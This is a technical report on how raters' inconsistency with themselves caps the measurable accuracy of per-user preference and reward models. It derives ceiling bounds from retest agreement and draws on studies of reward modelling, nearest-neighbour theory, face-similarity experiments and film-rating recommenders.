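# Rater self-consistency as a limit on measured per-user preference accuracy

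## Why a rater's self-disagreement limits what can be measured

Companies that build AI assistants learn what people like through pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same request and chooses the one they prefer. Researchers use many of these comparisons to train models that predict preferences, and some models predict those of one particular person rather than people in general. Researchers usually test a model by measuring how often it picks the response that the person picked. But people do not always make the same choice when they see a pair again, which limits how well any model can do on this test. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is the highest expected accuracy any predictor could reach against labels as noisy as those collected.

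Suppose a user named Ruth compares ten pairs of responses on Monday and the same ten on Thursday, without seeing her earlier answers. She makes the same choice on seven pairs and reverses her choice on three. Even a perfect model of Ruth, one that gives the exact probability that she will pick each response, has to predict a single response per pair, and that prediction is the same for both days. On each reversed pair, it matches one day's label and misses the other's. Even if the model is right about the other seven pairs on both days, it matches only 17 of Ruth's 20 labels.

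Those three misses do not mean the model lacks some fact about Ruth. If she picks response A three times in four, the best prediction is A every time, and it will be wrong one time in four. A larger model would miss just as often. Testing on more pairs would measure the model's score more precisely, but the score would still settle below 100%.

Three reversals in ten is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot answers that draw on a user's personal history, people who judged the same pairs again three days later made the same choice 68.0% of the time.

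### From comparisons to an accuracy score

Comparisons come from paid labellers and from ordinary users. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows examples of both. In an early Anthropic interface, a labeller holds a conversation with the model and then chooses between two possible replies. ChatGPT has shown its users two completions side by side. Arena, a public site for comparing models, also lets people declare a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a typical screen, where participants saw the query with Responses A and B side by side and marked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

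The design of the rating interface affects what a label can mean. Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so a rater with no preference had to lean one way. Lambert notes that, whatever the scale, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training, with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". This makes a firm conviction indistinguishable from a guess. The label is also purely relative, so a chosen response can be bad if the rater thought the alternative was worse.

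A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to score responses by how much people would prefer them. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of three about 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The formula can account for someone like Ruth because it gives a probability, but the accuracy test can't because it only marks each prediction right or wrong.

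Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that most reward models pool everybody's comparisons and learn a single notion of a good response. These shared models give the same prediction for every user, while a per-user model's score depends on who is judging. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) present one per-user model in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. It describes each user by a set of weights, split into a part common to the whole population and a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a shared model, so the two versions differ only in the personal part.

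To score either kind, researchers set aside some of each user's comparisons and fit the model on the rest. Per-user accuracy is the share of set-aside pairs in which the model gives the response the user chose the higher score. Only the order of the two scores matters, not their size or the gap between them. Xu and colleagues give the example of one pair with scores of 101 and 100 and another with scores of 1 and 0, which count the same.

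The details of the split also matter. Xu and colleagues report accuracy separately for "seen" users, whose other comparisons were in the main training data, and "unseen" users, for whom the model adapts to a small set of labelled comparisons before being tested on new ones. Eldagla and colleagues hold out whole conversation turns rather than single pairs, so that comparisons from the same turn don't appear in both training and test data.

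The personalisation gain is the accuracy of the per-user model minus that of the shared model on the same held-out judgments. Users normally make each of these judgments only once, so the test treats a single choice as the user's true preference. A per-user model that predicts what the user usually prefers is therefore marked wrong when the user happened to choose the other response.

### Four reasons for a reversal

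A rater may choose A on Monday and B on Thursday. All such reversals look alike in the data, but their causes and remedies are quite different.

One cause of self-disagreement is inattention. Raters get tired, skim a long answer or click the wrong button. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), which studies people who label the same texts twice, lists inattention as a possible source of their inconsistency. Such slips can happen on any pair, even one where the rater would normally have no doubt. Organisers can do more about inattention than about the other causes, for instance by including questions with obvious answers and dropping raters who get them wrong.

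Even a perfectly attentive rater can choose differently the second time when two responses are about equally good. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows two ChatGPT completions so similar that it is hard to say what preferring one would mean. In a Bradley–Terry model, such a pair has nearly equal scores, so each response has a nearly 50% chance of being chosen. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measures near-indifference in choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. It uses each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each fact about a patient, and it counts a choice as difficult when the two patients' weighted totals are close.

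The same raters will reverse more of their choices when the paired responses are closely matched than when one is clearly better, because they are nearly indifferent between close matches. Self-consistency therefore depends on both the rater and the pairs, and a figure from one dataset does not apply to another just because the raters are similar.

Psychologists have long argued that people often work out a preference when asked instead of retrieving one they already hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI. Suppose Ruth asks whether she should quit her job and gets one warm reply and one blunt, practical one. She might pick the warm reply on Monday, when she has tone in mind, and the blunt one on Thursday, when she is thinking about what she would do next. She paid attention both times and, unlike a nearly indifferent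 rater, may have found each choice easy.

How much signal such a judgment carries is debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, one can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. They do not accept that reading for what they call non-attitudes, where the rater has no view and answers only because the task requires it, or for choices that depend on something irrelevant, such as presentation order. They also consider the simpler explanation that raters are careless, but do not think it accounts for all of the inconsistency.

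Order effects complicate any ceiling on measured accuracy. If Ruth tends to pick the response on the left, a model given the screen layout could predict some of her reversals. A choice probability, the chance that a rater picks response A if asked about the same pair again, is therefore well defined only when the conditions under which the question is asked are fixed.

Finally, Ruth may have changed her mind. Perhaps she read about the topic on Tuesday and now sees that the answer she liked was shallow. Thursday's label is then the correct one and should replace Monday's. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and disregard those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. Occasion noise is variation in one rater's answers to the same item that does not reflect a lasting change of view, so it excludes real changes of mind. An analyst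 who counts them as noise will set the ceiling too low, because a model with access to Ruth's recent choices could have predicted her new ones.

Two answers per pair cannot show whether a rater changed their mind or the difference is noise. Six answers might, since A, A, A, B, B, B looks like a change of mind and A, B, B, A, B, A looks like noise. Over enough pairs, however, a rater who chooses at random will also produce a few sequences like the first. A reversal within an hour is unlikely to reflect a change of mind, but with so short a gap the rater may remember the first answer and repeat it. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output even twice.

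### Agreement with oneself and with others

Retest agreement is the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same answer both times. Ruth's is 70%. Inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Researchers who work with labelled text routinely report inter-rater agreement but seldom report retest agreement, though the two have to be interpreted together for per-user modelling.

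Suppose two users agree with each other on half of all pairs. If both are perfectly consistent and simply have different tastes, a per-user model can reach 100% accuracy. A shared model can reach only 75%, because it can match both users where they agree but only one of them on each disputed pair. If both users instead choose at random, they still agree half the time, but neither kind of model can expect to beat 50%, and modeling the users separately gains nothing. Inter-rater agreement is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires asking each user about the same pairs again.

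Abercrombie and colleagues propose sorting datasets by how consistently raters agree with one another and with themselves. They attribute disagreement between raters to differing perspectives if each rater gives consistent answers, but suspect an ambiguous or difficult task, or poor-quality work, if raters also contradict themselves. They also note that people often treat agreement between raters as the upper bound on a model's performance. That bound is wrong for a per-user model, because a model of one rater can match that rater far more often than another rater does.

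Ruth's judgments don't have to be correct for any of this to hold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it reliable but not accurate. If Ruth always prefers the response with the factual error, a model of her choices can still score 100%.

Raw agreement can flatter, because some of it would occur by chance. For verdicts that fall into categories, such as which of two responses is better, the conventional correction is Cohen's kappa:

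kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. Ruth's observed agreement is 0.70. Suppose the responses were randomly labeled A and B, and she picked A five times out of ten on Monday and four times out of ten on Thursday. If her choices on the two days were independent, she would pick A both times with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and B both times with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

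Suppose we instead label the same twenty choices "longer" and "shorter", and Ruth took the longer response eight times on Monday and seven times on Thursday. Chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.38, or about 0.21. Ruth is as consistent as before, but kappa is lower because the second calculation subtracts the agreement that a general preference for longer responses would produce.

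*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of whether AI judges agree with themselves, works through a more extreme case. If raters use one of two labels 95% of the time, chance agreement is about 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is below chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is helpful for comparing datasets whose labels are unevenly spread. But a ceiling on accuracy should start from raw agreement, because an accuracy score also gives a model full credit for matches that are easy to get by chance.

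Six bodies of data, from film ratings to reward models fitted to individual users, bear on how consistent raters are with themselves, what ceiling that consistency implies for measured accuracy, and whether a claimed personalisation gain fits under it. If a shared model already scores 70% on judgments whose ceiling is 75%, a per-user model can gain at most five percentage points. A reported gain of eight would mean that either the test set was favourable by chance or the ceiling estimate was wrong.

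## How to compute a ceiling from repeated comparisons

Take one pair of responses from which Ruth picks A with probability 0.8 whenever she sees it, and assume that her answer on one day has no effect on her answer on another. She picks A both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so her retest agreement on this pair is 0.68. The best prediction is A, which will be right 80% of the time. The same reasoning works for any choice probability p:

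retest agreement on one pair = p² + (1 − p)²

best accuracy on one pair = max(p, 1 − p)

Here max(p, 1 − p) means whichever of the two numbers is larger.

A model can match Ruth 80% of the time even though she matches herself only 68% of the time. The retest rate compares two of her noisy answers, and either may be the one she gives less often. The model always predicts her usual answer, so only one side of its comparison is noisy. A per-user model can therefore beat its users' retest rate without having seen the test answers or got lucky, and an analyst who uses the retest rate as the ceiling will reject some valid results.

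### What a retest rate implies about the ceiling

A real test set mixes easy and difficult pairs, and two answers per pair are too few to pin down the choice probability for any one of them. They do give the average retest agreement, r. To get from r to the noise ceiling, C, it helps to describe each pair by how strongly Ruth leans towards one of the responses. Let her lean, s, be the gap between her two choice probabilities, so that s = |2p − 1|. A coin flip has a lean of 0, a pair on which she always gives the same answer has a lean of 1, and a pair with p = 0.8 or p = 0.2 has a lean of 0.6. Rewriting the two formulas in terms of s and averaging over pairs gives:

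r = (1 + average of s²) / 2

C = (1 + average of s) / 2

So the retest rate tells us the average squared lean, but the ceiling depends on the average lean. Since s lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than s itself, and C must be at least r. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so the average lean is at most √(2r − 1). Together these give a range:

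r ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 68.0% of the time, so r = 0.68. If we treat the repeats as independent two-way choices, the ceiling on accuracy lies between r, or 0.68, and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2, or 0.80.

For a given repeat-agreement rate r, the ceiling depends on the mix of pairs. When r is 0.68, the ceiling is 0.80 if the choice probability p is 0.8 or 0.2 for every pair. It is 0.68 if raters are certain about 36% of the pairs and flip a coin on the other 64%, because a perfect model then predicts all of the certain pairs and half of the rest correctly. Most real collections of pairs probably fall between these cases. If choice probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, for example, r would be 0.667 and the ceiling 0.75.

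| Retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The range is never wider than 12.5 percentage points, and it narrows as raters become either very consistent or close to random. (For star ratings, the counterpart of this ceiling is a floor on the root-mean-square error.)

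### The link to nearest neighbours

In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar item in its training data. With enough data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second independent draw with the same probability p of a given label. The classifier is wrong whenever the two draws differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

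Cover and Hart compared this error with the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, R*, which is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, writes their result as:

average of 2p(1 − p) ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

Cover and Hart needed some conditions on how the data were distributed, but Devroye gives short proofs without them. The inequality follows in two steps. First, if x is the smaller of p and 1 − p, then p(1 − p) equals x(1 − x). Second, the function x(1 − x) curves downwards, so its average over many items can't exceed its value at the average x.

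When a person judges the same pair twice, the first judgment is the nearest neighbour of the second, at a distance of zero. The left side of the inequality is then the reversal rate, 1 − r, and R* is 1 − C. Substituting these, a step derived here, gives exactly the upper limit on the ceiling above. The lower limit, r ≤ C, holds because copying a neighbour's label can't be more accurate than the best possible classifier.

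Textbooks often quote a looser version, in which the nearest-neighbour classifier makes at most twice as many errors as the best classifier. For raters, this means that even a perfect model's error rate is at least half the reversal rate. With 32% reversals, even a perfect model mislabels at least 16% of comparisons, so the accuracy ceiling is at most 0.84. The full inequality lowers that limit to 0.80.

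### Estimating the ceiling directly

An analyst who wants a single estimate rather than a range can use a simple method for two-way classification from Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* The method averages the probability of the less likely label across items. This average estimates the lowest achievable error, and subtracting it from one gives the ceiling. The calculation uses only the probabilities, so it requires neither a trained model nor the items themselves. If the probabilities are exact, the estimate is right on average, and by the paper's formula, 1,000 items will put it within about two percentage points of the truth 95% of the time.

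A human rater's exact probabilities are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them from the share of a few labels that went to A. With two labels per pair, this overestimates the ceiling on average. When p = 0.8, Ruth's two labels agree 68% of the time, which gives an estimated ceiling of 1 for the pair. They disagree the other 32% of the time, which gives 0.5. The average estimate is 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.84, four points too high. Taking the majority of the two labels, scoring it on those same two labels, and counting a tie as half right gives the same number.

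Ruth's 17 matches out of 20 came from this kind of calculation. No fixed set of predictions could have matched more of those 20 labels, even if someone had chosen the predictions after seeing the labels. But this rate of 0.85 overstates the ceiling for fresh labels, which can't be above 0.82 when the retest rate is 0.70.

Ishida and colleagues prove that estimates from noisy probabilities are generally biased. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, establish the direction of the bias when the probabilities are shares of repeated labels. On average the estimate never overstates the lowest achievable error, so it never understates the ceiling. They also bound its size. With m labels per item, the bias from an item is no larger than

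p(1 − p) / (m × |2p − 1|)

or √(π / 2m), whichever is smaller. For lopsided items the bias shrinks quickly, in proportion to 1/m. For nearly even ones it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. At p = 0.8, ten labels are enough to bring the average estimate down to 0.801. At p = 0.5, where the true ceiling is 0.50, ten labels still give 0.62 and fifty give 0.56.

This bias matters more for preferences than for the photographs Ushio and colleagues use to demonstrate their bound. Those photographs have about 50 labels each and clearly separated classes, so the bias is at most 0.3 percentage points. Preference pairs vary much more in how close they are. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that people in general would prefer the chosen response in four preference datasets. In one, PKU, most probabilities were near one half, while in another, Skywork,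 most pairs had a clear favourite. These probabilities describe a population, not one user, but they are a good reason not to assume that a dataset has no close calls.

A safer calculation uses some labels to find the majority and different labels to score it. This tends to underestimate the ceiling, because the majority of a few labels is sometimes the response that Ruth usually rejects. If Ruth chooses A with probability p = 0.8, the majority of three earlier labels is A with probability 0.896. The expected accuracy on a new label is then 0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2, or about 0.74, which is below the true ceiling of 0.8.

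| Calculation for pairs with p = 0.8 | Average result |
|---|---|
| One earlier label predicts the next | 0.68 |
| Majority of three earlier labels predicts the next | 0.74 |
| Majority of five earlier labels predicts the next | 0.77 |
| Ceiling (always predict the likelier response) | 0.80 |
| Majority of two labels, scored on the same two | 0.84 |

An analyst with several labels per pair can report both kinds of estimate, since on average the ceiling lies between them.

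Estimating the ceiling from a reward model's probabilities instead of repeated comparisons can fail even when those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, as Ushio and colleagues explain. Calibrated means that responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time. A model that gives 50% for every pair is calibrated if A wins half the time overall, but its probabilities would imply a ceiling of 50% even if every user were perfectly consistent. In general, averaging max(p, 1 − p) over a calibrated model's probabilities returns that model's own expected accuracy (derived here), so any calibrated model appears to have reached the limit. Ushio and colleagues show that one standard correction, isotonic calibration, gives a sound estimate if the model's original scores put the items in the right order of probability, which is a demanding condition for a model of one user's tastes.

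### What extra repeats identify

The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter on reliability splits the variation in responses into contributions from the person, the item, the interaction between them, and random noise. The interaction covers cases like Ruth liking a particular response more than her general habits and its general popularity would predict, which is the kind of preference a per-user model is meant to capture. To separate the interaction from the noise, an analyst needs the same person to judge the same item at least twice, however many single judgments are available. The repeated answers let the analyst estimate the reversal rate, and half of that rate is the noise term, the average of p(1 − p).

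A third answer makes the estimate of r more precise but doesn't help locate the ceiling within the range that r allows. The chance that all three answers match is 1 − 3p(1 − p), and the retest rate already gives the average of p(1 − p). So both of the extreme mixes for r = 0.68 produce three matching answers 52% of the time.

Four answers do separate them. These figures, like the rest of the argument about third and fourth answers, are derived here.

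| Split of four answers | Every pair at p = 0.8 or 0.2 (ceiling 0.80) | 36% certain, 64% coin flips (ceiling 0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 41% | 44% |
| 3–1 | 44% | 32% |
| 2–2 | 15% | 24% |

The share of even splits gives the average of s⁴, which narrows the range of possible ceilings. If r is 0.68 and 20% of pairs split evenly, the ceiling must be between about 0.71 and 0.77. It is about 0.71 if some pairs are coin flips and the rest share one intermediate lean, and about 0.77 if the rater always makes the same choice on some pairs and the rest share one intermediate lean.

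*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies the related problem of ranking AI models by utility, meaning how much users value them, averaged over users who may want different things. Earlier work it cites shows that one comparison per user can't determine this ranking, even with unlimited users, because the share of wins doesn't show how strongly each user felt. The paper assumes, as the formulas above do, that repeats are independent once the user, task and pair of models are fixed. With d repeats, one of its methods recovers the first d terms of an infinite series for the difference in utility, and the remainder shrinks exponentially as d grows.

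The estimate of the ceiling improves slowly with more repeats. Because max(p, 1 − p) has a sharp corner at one half, which a short series approximates poorly, the ceiling remains hard to estimate for pairs between which the rater is nearly indifferent. Repeats are also scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and did not require anyone to judge the same pair again.

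### How noise shrinks a real gain

Noise also reduces the measured difference between two models that are both below the ceiling. The size of this effect, derived here, is easiest to see when noise is uniform. Suppose a user has a settled preference on every pair, and each label has the same chance e of coming out reversed. A model that matches the settled preference on a share t of pairs will have:

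measured accuracy = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = e + t(1 − 2e)

The e at the front is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one accuracy from another, and only the factor 1 − 2e remains. Two labels agree when both are reversed or neither is, so r = (1 − e)² + e², which makes 1 − 2e equal to √(2r − 1). Therefore:

measured gain = true gain × √(2r − 1)

At r = 0.68, e is 0.2 and the factor is 0.6. If a shared model matches 70% of settled preferences and a per-user model matches 80%, their measured accuracies are 62% and 68%, so a true gain of ten points appears as a gain of six.

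Dividing every published gain by this factor would be a mistake, because real noise varies from pair to pair. Pairs on which the two models make the same prediction contribute nothing to the gain. When the models disagree about a pair, the per-user model's expected advantage is the chance that the user picks its response minus the chance that she picks the other one. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of pairs and the per-user model always picks the user's likelier choice. If that difference, the user's lean, is 0.9 on those pairs, the measured gain is 18 points. If her lean is only 0.2, the gain is four points. Noise therefore reduces the measured gain only a little when personal taste decides pairs that users feel strongly about, and a great deal when taste decides only near-ties.

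### The available gain

The most a per-user model can gain over a shared model is the best per-user accuracy minus the best shared accuracy. The shared ceiling comes from the same formula as the per-user ceiling, but uses agreement between different raters instead of each rater's agreement with themselves.

For each pair, let q be the choice probability averaged over all users. The best shared model predicts whichever response has the higher average, so its accuracy on that pair is max(q, 1 − q). Two users drawn at random from a large group, giving one answer each, agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Write a for the average inter-rater agreement over pairs. Then, as derived here:

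available gain = average of max(p, 1 − p) − average of max(q, 1 − q)

a ≤ shared ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If users agree with themselves 68% of the time and with one another 58% of the time, the per-user ceiling is between 0.68 and 0.80 and the shared ceiling is between 0.58 and 0.70. The per-user ceiling can exceed the shared one by at most about 20 points, slightly less than 0.80 − 0.58, because those two extremes can't occur in the same data. This maximum occurs when all users always choose the same response on 16% of the pairs and split into two equal camps on the rest, with each user picking their own camp's response about 74% of the time.

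Measuring a requires different users to judge the same pairs. In ordinary chat logs, each user sees only responses to their own requests, so there is usually no inter-rater agreement to measure.

At the other extreme, the available gain in this example could be zero. Users can agree with themselves more than with each other even when they all favor the same option, because they may differ only in how certain they are. Suppose that, for one pair, half the users always pick A and the other half pick A 60% of the time. Average self-agreement is (1 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.76. The average probability of picking A is 0.8, so agreement between users is 0.68. The best prediction for every user is A, so both kinds of model score 80%.

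More generally, the gap between the two agreement rates is twice the variance of users' choice probabilities on a pair, averaged over pairs (derived here):

r − a = 2 × average variance of p across users

This variance includes differences in how certain users are as well as in which option they prefer, but only the latter can produce a gain. If the gap is zero, every user has the same choice probabilities and no gain is possible. If it is positive, a gain is possible but not guaranteed. A gain is guaranteed only when the lowest possible per-user ceiling is above the highest possible shared one, which requires 2a − 1 < (2r − 1)². At r = 0.68, agreement between users would have to be below about 56.5%. If it were 55%, the shared ceiling would be at most 0.66 and the available gain would be at least two points.

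When the averages leave the matter open, the analyst can look at particular users. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how often an annotator and an expert agree. For an annotator who is always careful, it becomes:

chance of agreement = ½ + 2(p − ½)(p′ − ½)

where p′ is the expert's choice probability. The same formula applies to any two users. If they lean the same way, they agree more than half the time, however unsure each of them is. Only users who lean in opposite directions agree less than half the time. Two users who reliably disagree on the same kinds of pairs are therefore much better evidence of an available gain than a high average retest rate.

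### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists and psychologists often report noise ceilings too, but many of these reflect variability between people as well as within each person. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, then tested how well six neural networks predicted the arrangements. A separate group of 12 people judged each set of 72 face pairs. The study defines the noise ceiling as the best performance a model could achieve given the variability both within and between people, and plots it with lower and upper bounds. In the first experiment, which used computer-generated faces seen from the front, all six networks fell below the ceiling.

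Researchers commonly compute the upper bound of such a band by comparing each person with a group average that includes that person, and the lower bound by leaving that person out of the average. For the same reason, scoring a majority label against the labels that decided it gives too high a result, while scoring it against new labels gives too low a result.

The band corresponds to the ceiling for a shared model, so it is the right standard for the networks in this study, which make the same predictions for every judge. A per-user model could exceed it without any error in the data, because it can predict some of the differences between people that an across-subject ceiling counts as noise. A paper that compares a personalised model with an across-subject ceiling could therefore miss substantial room for improvement and conclude that there is none.

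### When the assumptions fail

All of these formulas assume that repeats are independent and were collected under the same conditions as the test labels. The examples below are this report's own calculations, except where they come from a named study.

Memory is the most obvious way for independence to fail. Suppose every pair has p = 0.8 or 0.2, so the true ceiling is 0.80, but Ruth remembers half of her earlier answers and repeats them. Her retest rate rises from 0.68 to 0.84, and the formula puts the ceiling between 0.84 and 0.91, entirely above the true value. If she remembers only a quarter of them, the range is 0.76 to 0.86, which contains the true value but has too high an upper limit.

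Liu and colleagues include memory in their model of self-agreement. They have annotators label some pairs twice to check how carefully they work. An annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. A careful annotator's two labels differ with probability δ/2, so overall agreement is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2. In what they call the ideal case, careful annotators recall their preferences exactly and δ is zero. An agreement rate of 68% then means that the annotator was careful 36% of the time, which matches the bottom of the range, where the ceiling is 0.68. Whether a careful person repeated an answer from conviction or from memory matters little for catching careless workers, but it matters for a noise ceiling because a user who sees a new pair has no earlier answer to remember.

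Position bias can distort the ceiling in either direction. Suppose a user has firm preferences on 70% of pairs and picks the left-hand response on the other 30%. A model that reads only the two texts, tested on pairs in random order, can get only half of those left-hand picks right, so its true ceiling is 0.85. If the repeats keep the original order, retest agreement (r) is 1.00 and the formula gives a ceiling of 1.00, which is too high. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes that, in general, reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias. If every repeat reverses the order, the user switches on the 30% of pairs decided by position, r falls to 0.70, and the formula's highest possible ceiling is 0.82, which is too low. Choosing the order at random each time gives r = 0.85 and a range that contains the true ceiling.

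The analyst has to decide how to score ties before computing a ceiling. If "about the same" counts as a third answer that the model has to predict, the lower limit is still r, but the upper limit becomes (1 + √(2(3r − 1))) / 3. At r = 0.68, that is 0.81 instead of 0.80. Dropping ties makes much more difference. For example, a user who is certain about half of the pairs and indifferent about the rest has a retest rate and a ceiling of 75% if she has to choose every time. If she can declare a tie and the analyst discards those pairs, both rise to 100%, but the test is easier and half the size. A ceiling therefore applies only to accuracy scores that treat ties the same way.

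Ishida and colleagues tested their estimator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They sorted its ten classes into two groups in four different ways and estimated the lowest achievable error from about 50 new human labels per photograph. In all four versions, an image classifier called the Vision Transformer seemed to do better than the theoretical limit. They first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test photographs, but its error was also below the estimated limit on a fresh test set. A better explanation was that the original and new labels had been collected under different conditions. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the full-sized pictures, and people later removed mistakes. The new labellers had to identify each object from a tiny, blurry version, which made them less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against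 labels drawn from the new set, its error was about equal to the limit or slightly above it. It would be a similar mistake to apply a retest rate from paid raters answering a questionnaire to the choices people make while using a chatbot.

Real changes of mind lower the estimated ceiling. Suppose Ruth is certain about every pair but changes her mind on 10% of them between March and June. Her retest rate is 0.90, so the formula gives a ceiling between 0.90 and 0.95, even though her answers within either month are perfectly predictable. A model trained only on her March choices can't match more than 90% of her June choices, but one updated to reflect her changes could match them all.

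## Film ratings given twice by the same viewers

Researchers building recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products, encountered this problem in the 1990s. They used scores out of five or ten instead of pairwise comparisons, but they also tested their models against answers that the same people might not give again.

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes a film recommender that worked by email. New users rated the films they had seen from a list of 500, on a scale of 1 to 10, and received suggestions based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. The system held back a tenth of each new user's ratings, predicted them from the rest, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the real ratings. According to Bellogín, Said and de Vries in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*,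 Hill and colleagues set the upper limit on that correlation at the square root of the correlation between people's first and second ratings of the same films. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.81, the best possible predictions correlate with either set at 0.90. The limit is higher than the retest correlation because both sets of ratings contain random variation, while the best possible predictions contain none.

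The limit's usual name, the "magic barrier", comes from a 2004 paper by Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*. They noticed that many researchers' newest algorithms had about the same average error, 0.73 stars on a five-star scale. New algorithms often seemed to beat older ones, but the differences mostly disappeared once each had been tuned as well as possible. They speculated that the field was reaching a barrier where people's natural variability prevents much further progress.

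In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) compared ratings that the same people gave the same films on different occasions. They found root-mean-square differences of between 0.557 and 0.8156 stars. (A root-mean-square difference is the square root of the average squared difference, so large differences count for more.) These figures are not themselves the limit on measured accuracy, because both of the ratings being compared are noisy.

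### The smallest possible error

Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, set out a derivation of the barrier. Imagine that a user could rate the same film many times. Their ratings would have an average, the expected rating, and each individual rating would differ from it by some amount of noise:

rating = expected rating + noise

The noise averages zero by definition. Recommender researchers often score a model by its root-mean-square error (RMSE), and the prediction that minimises this error is the expected rating. A model that knew every user's expected rating for every film would still miss by the noise, so its error would be:

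magic barrier = √(average variance of the noise)

If all ratings are equally noisy, this is the standard deviation of the noise. If a model's prediction differs from the expected rating by d, its average squared error is the noise variance plus d².

The difference between two ratings of one film includes the independent noise from both, so its noise variance is twice that of a single rating. Amatriain's figures therefore have to be divided by √2, which puts the barrier between about 0.39 and 0.58 stars. The undivided figures are the error a model would make if it copied each user's earlier rating.

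Given these numbers, the algorithms that Herlocker and colleagues described had probably stalled for some reason other than rating noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the smallest possible average error is about 0.8 times the noise's standard deviation, or 0.31 to 0.46 stars here. The algorithms' average error was 0.73 stars. The comparison is rough because the people and films were different, but the gap is large.

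### Moviepilot

Moviepilot, a commercial film site, had more than a million users, who rated films from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (Said, Jain and colleagues, 2012) used a survey of its members to show that the magic barrier can be estimated by asking people about films they have already rated. For a few weeks in April and May 2011, participants saw films drawn at random from their own past ratings and gave new opinions, which did not appear in their profiles or affect their recommendations. They could skip any film, but only those who gave at least 20 opinions counted. The 306 users who qualified gave 6,299 opinions on 2,329 films, an average of just under 21 each, so most must have stopped soon after reaching the minimum.

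To estimate the barrier, Said and Bellogín take the mean of each user's ratings of a film, average the squared distances from that mean, average the results over all user–film pairs, and take the square root. This works well with many ratings per user–film pair, but Moviepilot had two. The mean of two ratings is usually closer to them than the true expected rating is, so the method tends to underestimate the variance. If a user gives a film 6 and then 8, the mean is 7 and each rating is 1 away from it, so the estimated variance is 1. The usual correction divides the sum of the squared distances by one less than the number of ratings, which gives 2.

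With two ratings, the uncorrected variance is on average half the true variance, so the estimated barrier is too low by a factor of √2. Bellogín and colleagues, using the same data, define the barrier from the raw difference between the two ratings, which makes it too high by the same factor.

| Quantity averaged before taking the square root | Estimate if every pair of ratings differs by 2 points | Error |
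|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the squared difference (Said and Bellogín) | 1.00 | 29% too low |
| Half of the squared difference | 1.41 | None on average |
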